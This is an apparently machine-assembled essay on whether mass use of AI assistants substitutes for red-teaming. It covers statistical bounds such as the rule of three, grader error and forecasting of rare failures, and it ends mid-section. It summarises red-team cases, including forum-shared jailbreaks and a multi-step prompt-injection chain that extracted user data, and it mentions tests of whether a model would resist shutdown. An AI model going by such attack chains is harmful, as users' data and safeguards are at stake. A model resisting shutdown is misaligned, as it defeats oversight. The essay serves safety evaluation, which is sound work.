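# Mass use of AI systems as adversarial testing: when ordinary failures tell as much as red-teaming

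## The claim that mass use amounts to adversarial testing

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to answer whatever its users type. Nobody can list everything people will type, so developers test a sample of inputs before release, and many also employ testers to attack the system. After release, the public continues the testing by using the system, and the most popular assistant receives more messages in a second than a typical test set contains.

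This has led some people to claim that mass use amounts to adversarial testing. They argue that among so many messages, some will make the system fail, and that users who get a bad answer will try again and tell others what worked. Ordinary use would then expose failures as an attack does, and it would no longer matter whether a message was innocent or written to cause a failure. On this view, an assistant with a clean record over a billion conversations has in effect passed an adversarial test. Part of the claim is simple arithmetic, but the conclusion about clean records needs much more support than that.

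A *natural input* is one that a user sends for their own purposes, without choosing it to make the system fail. If someone asks how to clean a stained bathtub and the assistant recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas, it has failed on a natural input. An *optimised input* is one that a person or a program chose or adjusted to make failure more likely. For example, a user whose plain request for a page of insults was refused might ask for them again as a scene from a play.

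*Adversarial search* is any process that tries inputs, observes the results and moves towards inputs that cause failure. It doesn't require malice. A child who asks one parent for sweets, is refused, and then tries a better story on the other parent is doing adversarial search. *Red-teaming* is organised adversarial search by testers who want to find failures before others do. The *natural failure rate* is the share of conversations in real use that contain a defined failure. If three conversations in 30 million contain the bleach advice, the natural failure rate for that failure is one in 10 million.

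Whether an input is natural or optimised depends on how it came about, which the wording alone may not show. Two people can send the same sentence, one out of curiosity and the other because a friend said it breaks the system. The idea that the line between natural and optimised inputs disappears is therefore partly right, since there may be no such line for any single input. Across many inputs, however, a process that seeks failures produces a very different mix from one that does not.

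*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI Red Team imitates not only scammers and other attackers but also ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

### Accidents and opponents

Engineers met this problem long before chatbots. Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Programming Satan's Computer*, examined cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines on a network use to verify each other's identity. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet specialists kept finding errors in protocols years after they were published. Anderson and Needham attributed this to the opponent, who can alter messages at will and so make the network behave like a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They called this Satan's computer, in contrast to Murphy's, where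 things go wrong without anyone intending it. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, used the contrast to define a reliable program as one that keeps working despite random errors, and a secure program as one that keeps working against an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail.

One of their cases shows how much the two properties can differ. In 1982 Denning and Sacco proposed a protocol for Alice to send Bob a new secret key. Alice signs the key together with a timestamp, then encrypts the result so that only Bob can open it. In 1994 Abadi noticed that the signed part did not include the intended recipient's name. Bob can therefore remove the outer encryption, re-encrypt the signed part for a third person, Charlie, and impersonate Alice to him until the timestamp expires.

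Honest traffic could not have exposed this flaw. The protocol works as long as every Bob keeps the key to himself, so a log of a billion honest runs would show no failures, even though a dishonest Bob succeeds on his first attempt. This follows from the structure of the flaw and doesn't depend on the twelve years it went unnoticed. Those years are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure how long specialists took to spot an error in a published design, not how much traffic ran without exposing it.

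Ordinary users and attackers sometimes find the same flaw. Anderson's *Security Engineering* describes early remote car locks whose sixteen-bit codes allowed only 65,536 possibilities. Drivers occasionally unlocked a stranger's car by mistake. By the mid-1990s thieves could get devices that tried every code in turn, ten a second, and found the right one in under an hour on average, after about 33,000 tries. Thieves could also record the unlocking signal in the morning and replay it at night. A manufacturer with perfect records of drivers' mishaps would have learnt about the short codes but not the replay weakness, because no driver replays a stranger's signal by accident.

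### Volume, retries and sharing

The claim about mass use rests on three mechanisms, and any of them can hold without the others.

The simplest argument for the claim is volume. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of messages and users send *N* messages, the expected number of failures is *p* times *N*. At a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages would occur about 100 times a day. A tester who sent 1,000 messages of the same sort would have about one chance in 10,000 of seeing it.

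A billion messages a day is now a low figure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. That count excludes the business and education plans. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). If each of them sent as many messages as users did in 2025, the total would now be about 4.4 billion a day, and the one-in-10-million failure would occur about 440 times a day. This extrapolation may well be too low, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at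 the start.

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so mass use exposes rare answers to common inputs as well as rare inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can refuse a request on most attempts and still produce a harmful answer on a few.

People send messages because they want things like recipes and cover letters, so a high volume of use does not direct testing toward particular weaknesses. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing make up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Games and role play account for only 0.4% of messages, though that is still around 10 million a day. Even a billion messages sample only what people happen to want, and may leave much of the space of possible inputs untested.

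Retries add steering, because a user who gets a refusal or a useless answer, rewords the message and sends it again has begun a small adversarial search, usually without thinking of it as one. In a hypothetical case, suppose that a failure needs three features in the same message, and that each feature appears independently in one natural message in 1,000. All three then occur together once in a billion messages. But a user who can tell from each answer whether the latest change brought them closer can look for the features one at a time, at about 1,000 random tries each, and needs roughly 3,000 tries instead of a billion.

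The example depends on the user being able to see partial progress. If the answers look the same until all three features are present, retrying is no better than volume and again takes a billion attempts. The example also depends on patience, because few people will send 3,000 versions of a request for help with an email, whereas a program can do so overnight.

When someone who finds a flaw shares it, others can exploit it without having to search. Anderson and Needham describe a British bank whose cards carried the customer's encrypted PIN but did not link it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that he could write someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the trick to other criminals, and the fraud led to at least two trials before the bank changed its system.

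Inputs that break AI systems spread in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that *jailbreaks* written by hand, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, circulate on online forums far more widely than adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that a program computes for the same purpose. The first person to send an input may have sent it naturally and been surprised by the result, but the same input becomes an optimised one when others copy it because it produces the failure. A famous assistant's traffic therefore includes both natural and optimised inputs, and some of it is adversarial search.

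### The weak claim and the strong claim

The claim that mass use amounts to adversarial testing has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that rare failures will occur once enough people use a system. The strong version is that a deployment record, meaning the log of what happened in real use and what people noticed, can replace red-teaming.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, state the weak claim directly. They point out that evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions, so a model can behave well throughout a beta test and still give out dangerous information after release. A developer that releases a model to a small group first is testing it through real use, and their point is a warning about how little such a test can catch.

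However, their evidence concerns a large volume of misuse attempts. In their misuse experiments, a language model wrote queries designed to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and they sampled 100,000 queries from each prompt given to that model. These are optimised inputs from an attacker who does not adapt. The experiments show how risk grows with the number of misuse attempts, but not whether questions about bathtubs ever elicit such instructions. They also don't include retries or sharing.

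The weak claim also does not imply the strong one. The weak claim is that failures can be expected to appear if the failure rate is above zero. The strong claim requires concluding from a record without failures that a determined opponent would not find any either. That conclusion holds only if every failure the opponent could cause also occurs in ordinary traffic often enough to show up, and somebody notices when it does. The Denning–Sacco protocol fails the first condition completely.

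Some evidence does support the claim. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management, not from clever attacks on the cryptography. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks that use the model's internal mathematics, and sometimes better. If most real attacks are this simple, a large and curious public may well stumble on many of them.

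Ordinary use doesn't expose every failure, though, and the ones it misses can be serious. In one operation, Microsoft's testers used instructions in a language with little training data to identify a product's internal functions. They then planted a hidden instruction that made the system write a script to run those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step depended on the one before, so a customer seems unlikely to carry out the whole sequence by accident.

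Schneier's distinction counts against the strong claim because he treats resistance to random faults and resistance to an adversary as separate achievements. Anderson and Needham hoped for some transfer in the opposite direction, with lessons from Satan's computer, which an adversary controls, perhaps helping with Murphy's, which fails at random. None of these works argues that a clean record of ordinary use can stand in for an attack. That conclusion rests on the assumption that a large volume of use, combined with users' retries and sharing, covers everything an attacker would try.

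How much the gap matters depends on whether we judge an assistant's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers and users intend) by its average behaviour or by its worst. Suppose assistant A gives the bleach advice at random, once in 10 million messages, whatever the user types, while assistant B gives it only after one peculiar phrase, and then every time. If nobody sends the phrase, B has the better record. But anyone who knows the phrase can make B fail at will, whereas they would need about 10 million attempts to make A fail.

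For bleach advice, the average seems the right standard. The harm falls on people who did not want the failure, it grows with the number of times the failure happens, and hardly anyone has a reason to look for the wording that triggers it. For instructions to make a chemical weapon, the worst case seems the better standard. Somebody may want that failure badly enough to search for it, and a single success can be a catastrophe, which is why Jones and colleagues ask whether it will happen even once. The strong claim is attractive because it would let a developer infer the worst case from the average case. For failures that people seek, that inference is the step that most needs proof.

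### Questions for a judge of a deployment record

The order matters here, because a poor answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which failure is at issue, how bad is a single instance, and does anyone have a reason to seek it?
2. Which system produced the record? ChatGPT has run on a series of different models since its launch, with occasional changes to the models and their standing instructions in between, so a long record may describe several systems.
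3. How many conversations does the record cover, and which are missing? Chatterji and colleagues left deleted conversations and banned accounts out of the messages they classified. For a study of how people use ChatGPT that is reasonable, but in a count of failures it could remove many of the users who were trying to cause them.
4. If the failure had occurred, would the developer or anyone else have noticed?
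5. Given those answers, what natural failure rate can the record rule out, and does it support any forecast about failures rarer than that?
6. How much adversarial search did the traffic contain? Did users retry with changes and copy one another, or did most of them ask once and leave?
7. How does the evidence compare with that from a red-teaming campaign that looked for the same failure and found nothing?
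8. Which failures could an opponent reach that no plausible amount of this traffic would?

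## What a given number of conversations can show

Suppose for now that users never retry and never copy one another, so a developer can rely only on the volume of conversations. The developer has a large number of ordinary conversations, none of which contains the failure in question. A short formula gives the highest natural failure rate that is still plausible given this record, but the number of conversations entered into it depends on choices people make before they start counting.

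### What to count

A failure rate can be given per message, per conversation or per user. At ChatGPT's volume in July 2025, a failure in one message in 10 million would have occurred 1,800 times a week. If nobody met it twice, about one user in 390,000 would have seen it in a given week, and about one in 7,500 over a year. A developer can therefore make the failure sound rare by quoting the rate per message, while a critic can make it sound more common by quoting the rate per user. Conversations are usually the most sensible unit, because some failures build up over several messages and users often reword a request within the same conversation.

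The number of conversations in which the failure could have occurred also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss this choice of measure for safety-critical computers. A nuclear reactor's shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so they suggest measuring its chance of failing when called upon. Flight controls are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may make more sense than a rate per hour.

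Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about mixing cleaning products. A billion conversations then include only 100,000 in which the assistant had much reason to mention bleach and vinegar. The rest lower the rate of the bleach advice per conversation, but they are poor evidence about what the assistant will tell the next person who asks how to clean a stained bathtub.

The definition of failure can change the measured failure rate several times over. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave language models 90 risky requests from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, 100 times each at the models' least random setting. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 1,262 times per 100,000 answers when only harmful answers counted as failures. For the same set of answers, the rate rose to 7,821 when nonsense and answers that never explicitly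 refused also counted.

The comparison between models also depended on which answers counted as failures. Google's Gemma 3N E4B produced about four times as many failures as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted. Adding answers without an explicit refusal raised the ratio to eleven to one, because Gemma often deflected a request without refusing it. Adding nonsensical answers, almost all of which came from GPT-OSS-20B, lowered it to two and a half to one. Gemma did worse each time, but any one of these ratios alone gives a poor idea of how much worse.

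### False alarms

Nobody can read a billion conversations, so developers rely on a *grader*, usually another language model, to flag failures. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false flags can easily outnumber real failures. Suppose that one conversation in a million contains a real failure, and that the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. A billion conversations would then contain 1,000 real failures and produce about 100,000 false flags, so about 99% of the flags would be wrong even if the grader caught every failure. The expected proportion would be the same for a million conversations.

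With a grader like this, no large record appears free of failures until somebody has checked the flags. At two minutes each, 100,000 flags would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading a random 1,000 of them should turn up about ten real failures, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate but leaves the other failures unidentified. A developer could also estimate the number of real failures by subtracting the expected number of false flags from the total, but only if they knew the false-alarm rate to much better than 1%, because the real failures here add only 1% to the false flags.

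A second grader would leave only about ten of the 100,000 false flags if its errors were as rare as the first grader's and independent of them, but independence is hard to get. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program, in the hope that one version would work where another failed. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for any program. Similarly, if one grader wrongly flags a joke about poisoning the neighbours, the second may well do the same.

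The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated prevalence of the disorder was one in 250,000. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate was only one in 14,000, but even that would produce nearly 18 false positives for every real case, so they put the chance that she had the disorder at 5.3%.

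They also warn that assuming the worst about a test can put the patient at risk. When they used the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the 13,000 negatives, the chance that the baby was ill fell below 2%. A safety team that assumes the worst about its grader will likewise find it easier to dismiss a correct flag.

Faster computing has made graders more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their subject after 20 years and noted that faster machines had made very extensive testing feasible. That leaves other doubts, such as whether the *test oracle*, the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct, can be trusted. When a billion of an assistant's conversations have to be checked, the grader is the test oracle.

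### The rule of three

Suppose the grader is perfect and each conversation contains the failure with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation doesn't contain the failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the *n* conversations do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Natural failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 conversations | Chance of at least one failure in 1 billion conversations |
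|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | practically certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 9.5% |

To judge a clean record, we reason in the other direction and ask how high *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising, which usually means that its probability is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

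The standard source for the rule of three is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's medical article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In one of its examples, which Winkler and colleagues revisit, a long-established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the rate for the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would react.

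*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this level of confidence. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model with a perfect score could plausibly still fail on about one in 170 requests of that kind.

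If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the natural failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000, or about one in 33,000, with 95% confidence. For a billion conversations without a failure, the bound is 3 in a billion. At that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would still expect three failures every day, or about 1,100 a year. At 99% confidence, the bound for *n* conversations rises from 3/*n* to about 4.6/*n*, so establishing the same bound requires more conversations. A single observed failure raises the 95% bound only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

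In all of these formulas, *n* is the number of conversations that a person or program checked. A developer who has a billion conversations but grades a random 100,000 of them can claim only the bound for 100,000. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles. If the developer relies on users to report failures, unreported failures can weaken the bound far more.

The rule also applies to the grader. Broadwater used a language model as the grader and checked 100 of its labels by hand. Even if all 100 were right, the grader's error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which is more than the 1.3% rate at which it found harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B. To show that a grader's false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million harmless conversations with no false flags, and would have to know by some other means that they were harmless.

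Winkler and colleagues object that the rule ignores everything else we know. For the contrast agent, they first assume that the new drug is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is less than five times as high. With that assumption, the 167 patients without a bad reaction give an upper limit of 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Both calculations use the same patients, so the whole difference comes from the starting assumption.

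A developer with long experience of similar models can argue in the same way, and sometimes should. But a sceptic who starts from a different assumption will get a different limit from the same log. The rule of three has the advantage that both can agree on the arithmetic, provided the conversations are independent.

### Why conversations are not independent

Broadwater also forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, but calls this a first-order approximation. The formula assumes that answers are independent and conditions are fixed. It does not model gradual drift, users who adapt, failures that occur together, or deliberate attacks.

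Broadwater's rates come from prompts chosen because they are risky, so the formula's estimates based on them apply only to similar traffic. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembled those prompts and the rest were harmless, 100,000 conversations would contain about one harmful answer, not 1,262.

Dependence between failures does not change their expected number, because averages add up whether or not the events are related, but it does change how much a clean record proves. Suppose we expect three failures in a record. If they occur independently, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, which is the basis of the rule of three. If they always come in groups of ten, perhaps because a whole class sends the same homework question, we should expect 0.3 groups, and the chance of seeing none rises to 74%, so a clean record is weak evidence of a lower failure rate.

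Real traffic has many such groups. One person asks similar things in a similar style week after week. Thousands of people paste in the same exam question or use the same template for a cover letter. Survey statisticians, who face this problem when they interview several members of one household, divide the sample size by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of conversations in each group, and *ρ* is the correlation between two conversations in the same group. For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 between one user's conversations means that if one of them contains the failure, each of the others has about a one-in-ten chance of containing it too.

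With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A billion conversations give about as much information as 345 million independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 to 8.7 in a billion. The correlation is assumed for illustration, and the formula is only approximate for a record with no failures. If a small group of users encounter the failure in a tenth of their conversations and everyone else never does, an exact calculation gives a factor of about 2.3 instead of 2.9. Both corrections are modest compared with the effect of a poor grader.

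Correlation matters far more in larger groups. However many conversations a group contains, it is never worth more than 1/*ρ* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, all of one user's conversations count for at most ten independent ones. If a million students paste in the same essay question, even a correlation of 0.001 reduces their conversations to about 1,000 independent tests. Developers could estimate these correlations from more common failures in their own logs, although rare failures might cluster differently.

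Broadwater's experiment has the same structure, because the 9,000 answers from each model come from only 90 prompts. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 would give about as much information as 178 independent answers. Broadwater acknowledges that calculations that assume independence may be too optimistic, and computes the margins of error for the comparison of the models' randomness settings by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers.

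Language divides traffic on a larger scale. If most users write in English, a billion conversations may include only a million in some smaller language. If none of that million shows a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that language's speakers is 3 in a million, a thousand times higher than the bound for all the conversations together. Microsoft's testers got into one product using instructions in a language with little training data, so it is risky to assume that English results carry over to such languages.

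### What happens when the model changes

The rule of three assumes that every conversation tested the same system. Assistants change often, and after each change some of the old record may no longer apply. Suppose a billion clean conversations are spread equally over ten versions of a model. The current version has handled only 100 million of them, so the upper bound on its failure rate, based on its own record, is 3 in 100 million, ten times the bound for the whole billion.

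Discarding the other 900 million conversations seems too strict, because a new version usually has much in common with the one before. If each old conversation counted as half a new one, the total would be equivalent to 550 million and the bound would be about 5.5 in a billion. But the choice of one half is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers build trust in a mechanical product through small improvements that each change only a few parts, but they found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Retraining a language model can alter answers that nobody meant to change, so a developer has even less reason to assume that a small update has small effects.

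When a developer fixes a failure, the fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. In their view, the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. A claim that an assistant has had no failures since its last update may therefore rest on very few conversations, and almost any developer can make that claim shortly after an update.

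The users change as well. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another because people use it differently. A year of answering questions about recipes doesn't show how reliably an assistant would manage people's bank accounts.

### Rare faults and very high reliability

There is good evidence for the weak claim that rare failures appear once enough people use a system. Littlewood and Strigini cite data that Adams published in 1984 on large software systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Someone running one copy would not expect to meet any particular one of these faults. But 10,000 copies running day and night accumulate 5,000 years in six months, so each fault would turn up somewhere about twice a year.

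The same data suggest that mass use will keep finding failures for a long time. If a system had 1,000 such faults, each copy would fail about once every five years, and repairing one fault would prevent only one failure in 1,000. Common faults tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

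They then consider what we can conclude if testing produces no failures. For someone who begins with no opinion about the system's reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failure, after running for a time *t*₀ without one, is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀ this is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of failing in the next 1,000.

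This was a problem for aviation, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no prior opinion would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years, before giving it even odds of lasting another billion. The requirement was not absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with exactly that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

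Strong prior knowledge could close the gap, but it would have to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds of a million hours without failure but is willing to test for only 1,000. The observer must already believe in those odds almost fully before testing, and the test adds very little. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they doubt that a good development process alone can supply it.

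A popular AI assistant seems to escape this problem, since its use can produce a billion trials in a day. This does not necessarily conflict with Littlewood and Strigini's position. In 2011 they complained that others had misread them as setting fixed numerical limits on what testing can show, when they had argued only that the limits depend on how much evidence someone can collect. With enough conversations, a trustworthy grader and a stable model, a developer can show that the average failure rate is very low.

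However, the formula works with conversations in place of hours, and a service that collects more conversations also exposes more people to any failures. If traffic is steady, a day without a failure gives even odds of a failure the next day, and the same holds for a year, whether the assistant handles a thousand conversations a day or a billion. If traffic grows, a failure becomes more likely. ChatGPT's daily messages increased almost sixfold in the year to June 2025. If the number of conversations grew that much from one year to the next, a first year without a failure would give only about a 15% chance of a second.

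Telephone exchanges show how good a record from mass use can be. Littlewood and Strigini report that the Bell system's switches, which contained complex software, met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year. The operators knew this from statistics on many copies in service, but the record held only until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The statistics also came from switches that were already carrying calls. Before release, a developer has a much smaller sample and can learn about failures too rare to appear in it only by extrapolating.

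## Forecasting failures rarer than the test sample

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 test queries, reads one answer to each and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so 100,000 queries of the same kind might produce anywhere from zero to 300 failures. The developer can narrow that range by measuring how close each of the 1,000 queries came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures from these measurements.

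### From near misses to a forecast

Their method starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that the model produces the failure when it answers the query once. A tester can measure this by sending the same query thousands of times and counting the failures. A faster way uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every word it might write next. With these, a tester can choose one harmful sentence in advance and calculate how likely the model is to write it, even if the chance is one in a billion.

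The forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test query.
2. Rank the queries. Out of 1,000, the highest probability estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. The level that a fraction 1/*n* of queries reach or exceed is the *top 1/n quantile*.
3. Convert each of the ten highest probabilities *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
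4. Plot the ten scores against the logarithm of *n* and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

If we write each probability as a power of ten, a straight line in the score means that every tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent by the same number. In an invented example, the highest of 1,000 elicitation probabilities is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁸, and the eight between them lie on the same line. Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast highest probability is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

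| Number of queries *n* | Score of the top 1/*n* quantile | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million | test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the queries sent after release. In the example, it is about one in 10 for 100,000 queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. For a threshold of one half, the share is about one query in 5.4 million, where the line reaches one half.

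*Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. For queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries is about 43%, because many other queries each add a small chance of failure to that of the worst query. The test of 1,000 queries had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of producing a failure.

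The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three general shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the plot in step 4 approximately straight at the top end. They justify this choice partly by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall in a regular way as developers use more computing power. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only successful forecasts can show that it works.

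### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the evidence comes from the misuse experiments mentioned earlier, which covered ten requests about chemicals and nine about biological agents. Jones and colleagues took the model-written queries for each request, removed any that contained the key word of the answer, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas, and split the rest into evaluation and deployment sets. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models and the *base models* behind them, the versions not yet trained as assistants.

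They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation queries and calculates how far its upper tail should extend. They report average errors in powers of ten, which the table converts into factors.

| Quantity | Average error of the straight-line forecast | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
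| Behaviour frequency | factor of about 6 | factor of about 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 evaluation queries | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

The baseline does badly because the shape of its curve depends mostly on typical queries, while the risk comes from the most extreme ones. Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the straight-line forecast's average error for worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 to about 20, but hardly changed the baseline's error.

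Across all the worst-query settings, 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. These figures are good for such long extrapolations, but the misses were large. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method's errors tended to be on the safe side, since it underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

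Most of these results concern one chosen sentence per request, but a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted every answer that contained the key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But this task was easier, since assuming that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the evaluation gave an average error of about a factor of three. Counting answers with the key word is also a crude measure of harm, because it includes warnings never to mix bleach with vinegar.

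Another experiment came closer to ordinary use. A model wrote about 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medical advice. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely the assistant was to choose the worse of two answers to questions such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. The model didn't write these prompts to cause failures, so they resemble natural inputs, but an assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behavior in a real conversation.

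The forecasts were also used to decide whether a red-teamer with a fixed budget should generate a few queries with an expensive model or many with a cheap one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the results of the two options differed by a factor of more than 100. The forecasts seem more useful for spotting large differences in risk than for settling close decisions.

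### What the extrapolation assumes

Within each misuse experiment, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same instructions to the same model. The experiments therefore tested the forecasts on more queries, but not on different kinds of queries. Real traffic changes after release, and some users retry. Jones and colleagues suggest building evaluation sets from past usage or small beta tests, and acknowledge that they did not test the method on changing inputs or adaptive attackers.

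A later paper, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates how likely each of 12 models is to use extreme amounts of computing resources in response to a prompt. The estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts as well as with the model. Deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations, offers a more realistic mix but can't measure the rates of very rare failures.

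Long extrapolations are another concern. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three powers of ten, because checking longer ones would have required millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to extend to real deployments, since a billion queries are only a little further along a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion crosses six powers of ten, and a small error in the slope of the line affects the forecast more the further the line is extended. If the line in the invented example had passed through 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 would be about one in 90 instead of one in 10.

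The line also has no upper limit below certainty. In the example, it predicts that the worst of a billion queries would produce the failure 87% of the time. One of the other two shapes in extreme value theory has an upper limit. If a safeguard kept every elicitation probability below one in 1,000, the straight line would be badly wrong. In the test of budget decisions, the forecasts did tend to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Jones and colleagues leave checking the choice of shape and estimating the uncertainty to future work.

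The method can also underestimate risk because it relies on near misses. Assistant B from the earlier example recommends mixing bleach with vinegar only after one peculiar phrase. If no evaluation query comes close to that phrase, the ten highest scores won't reflect the failure.

### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

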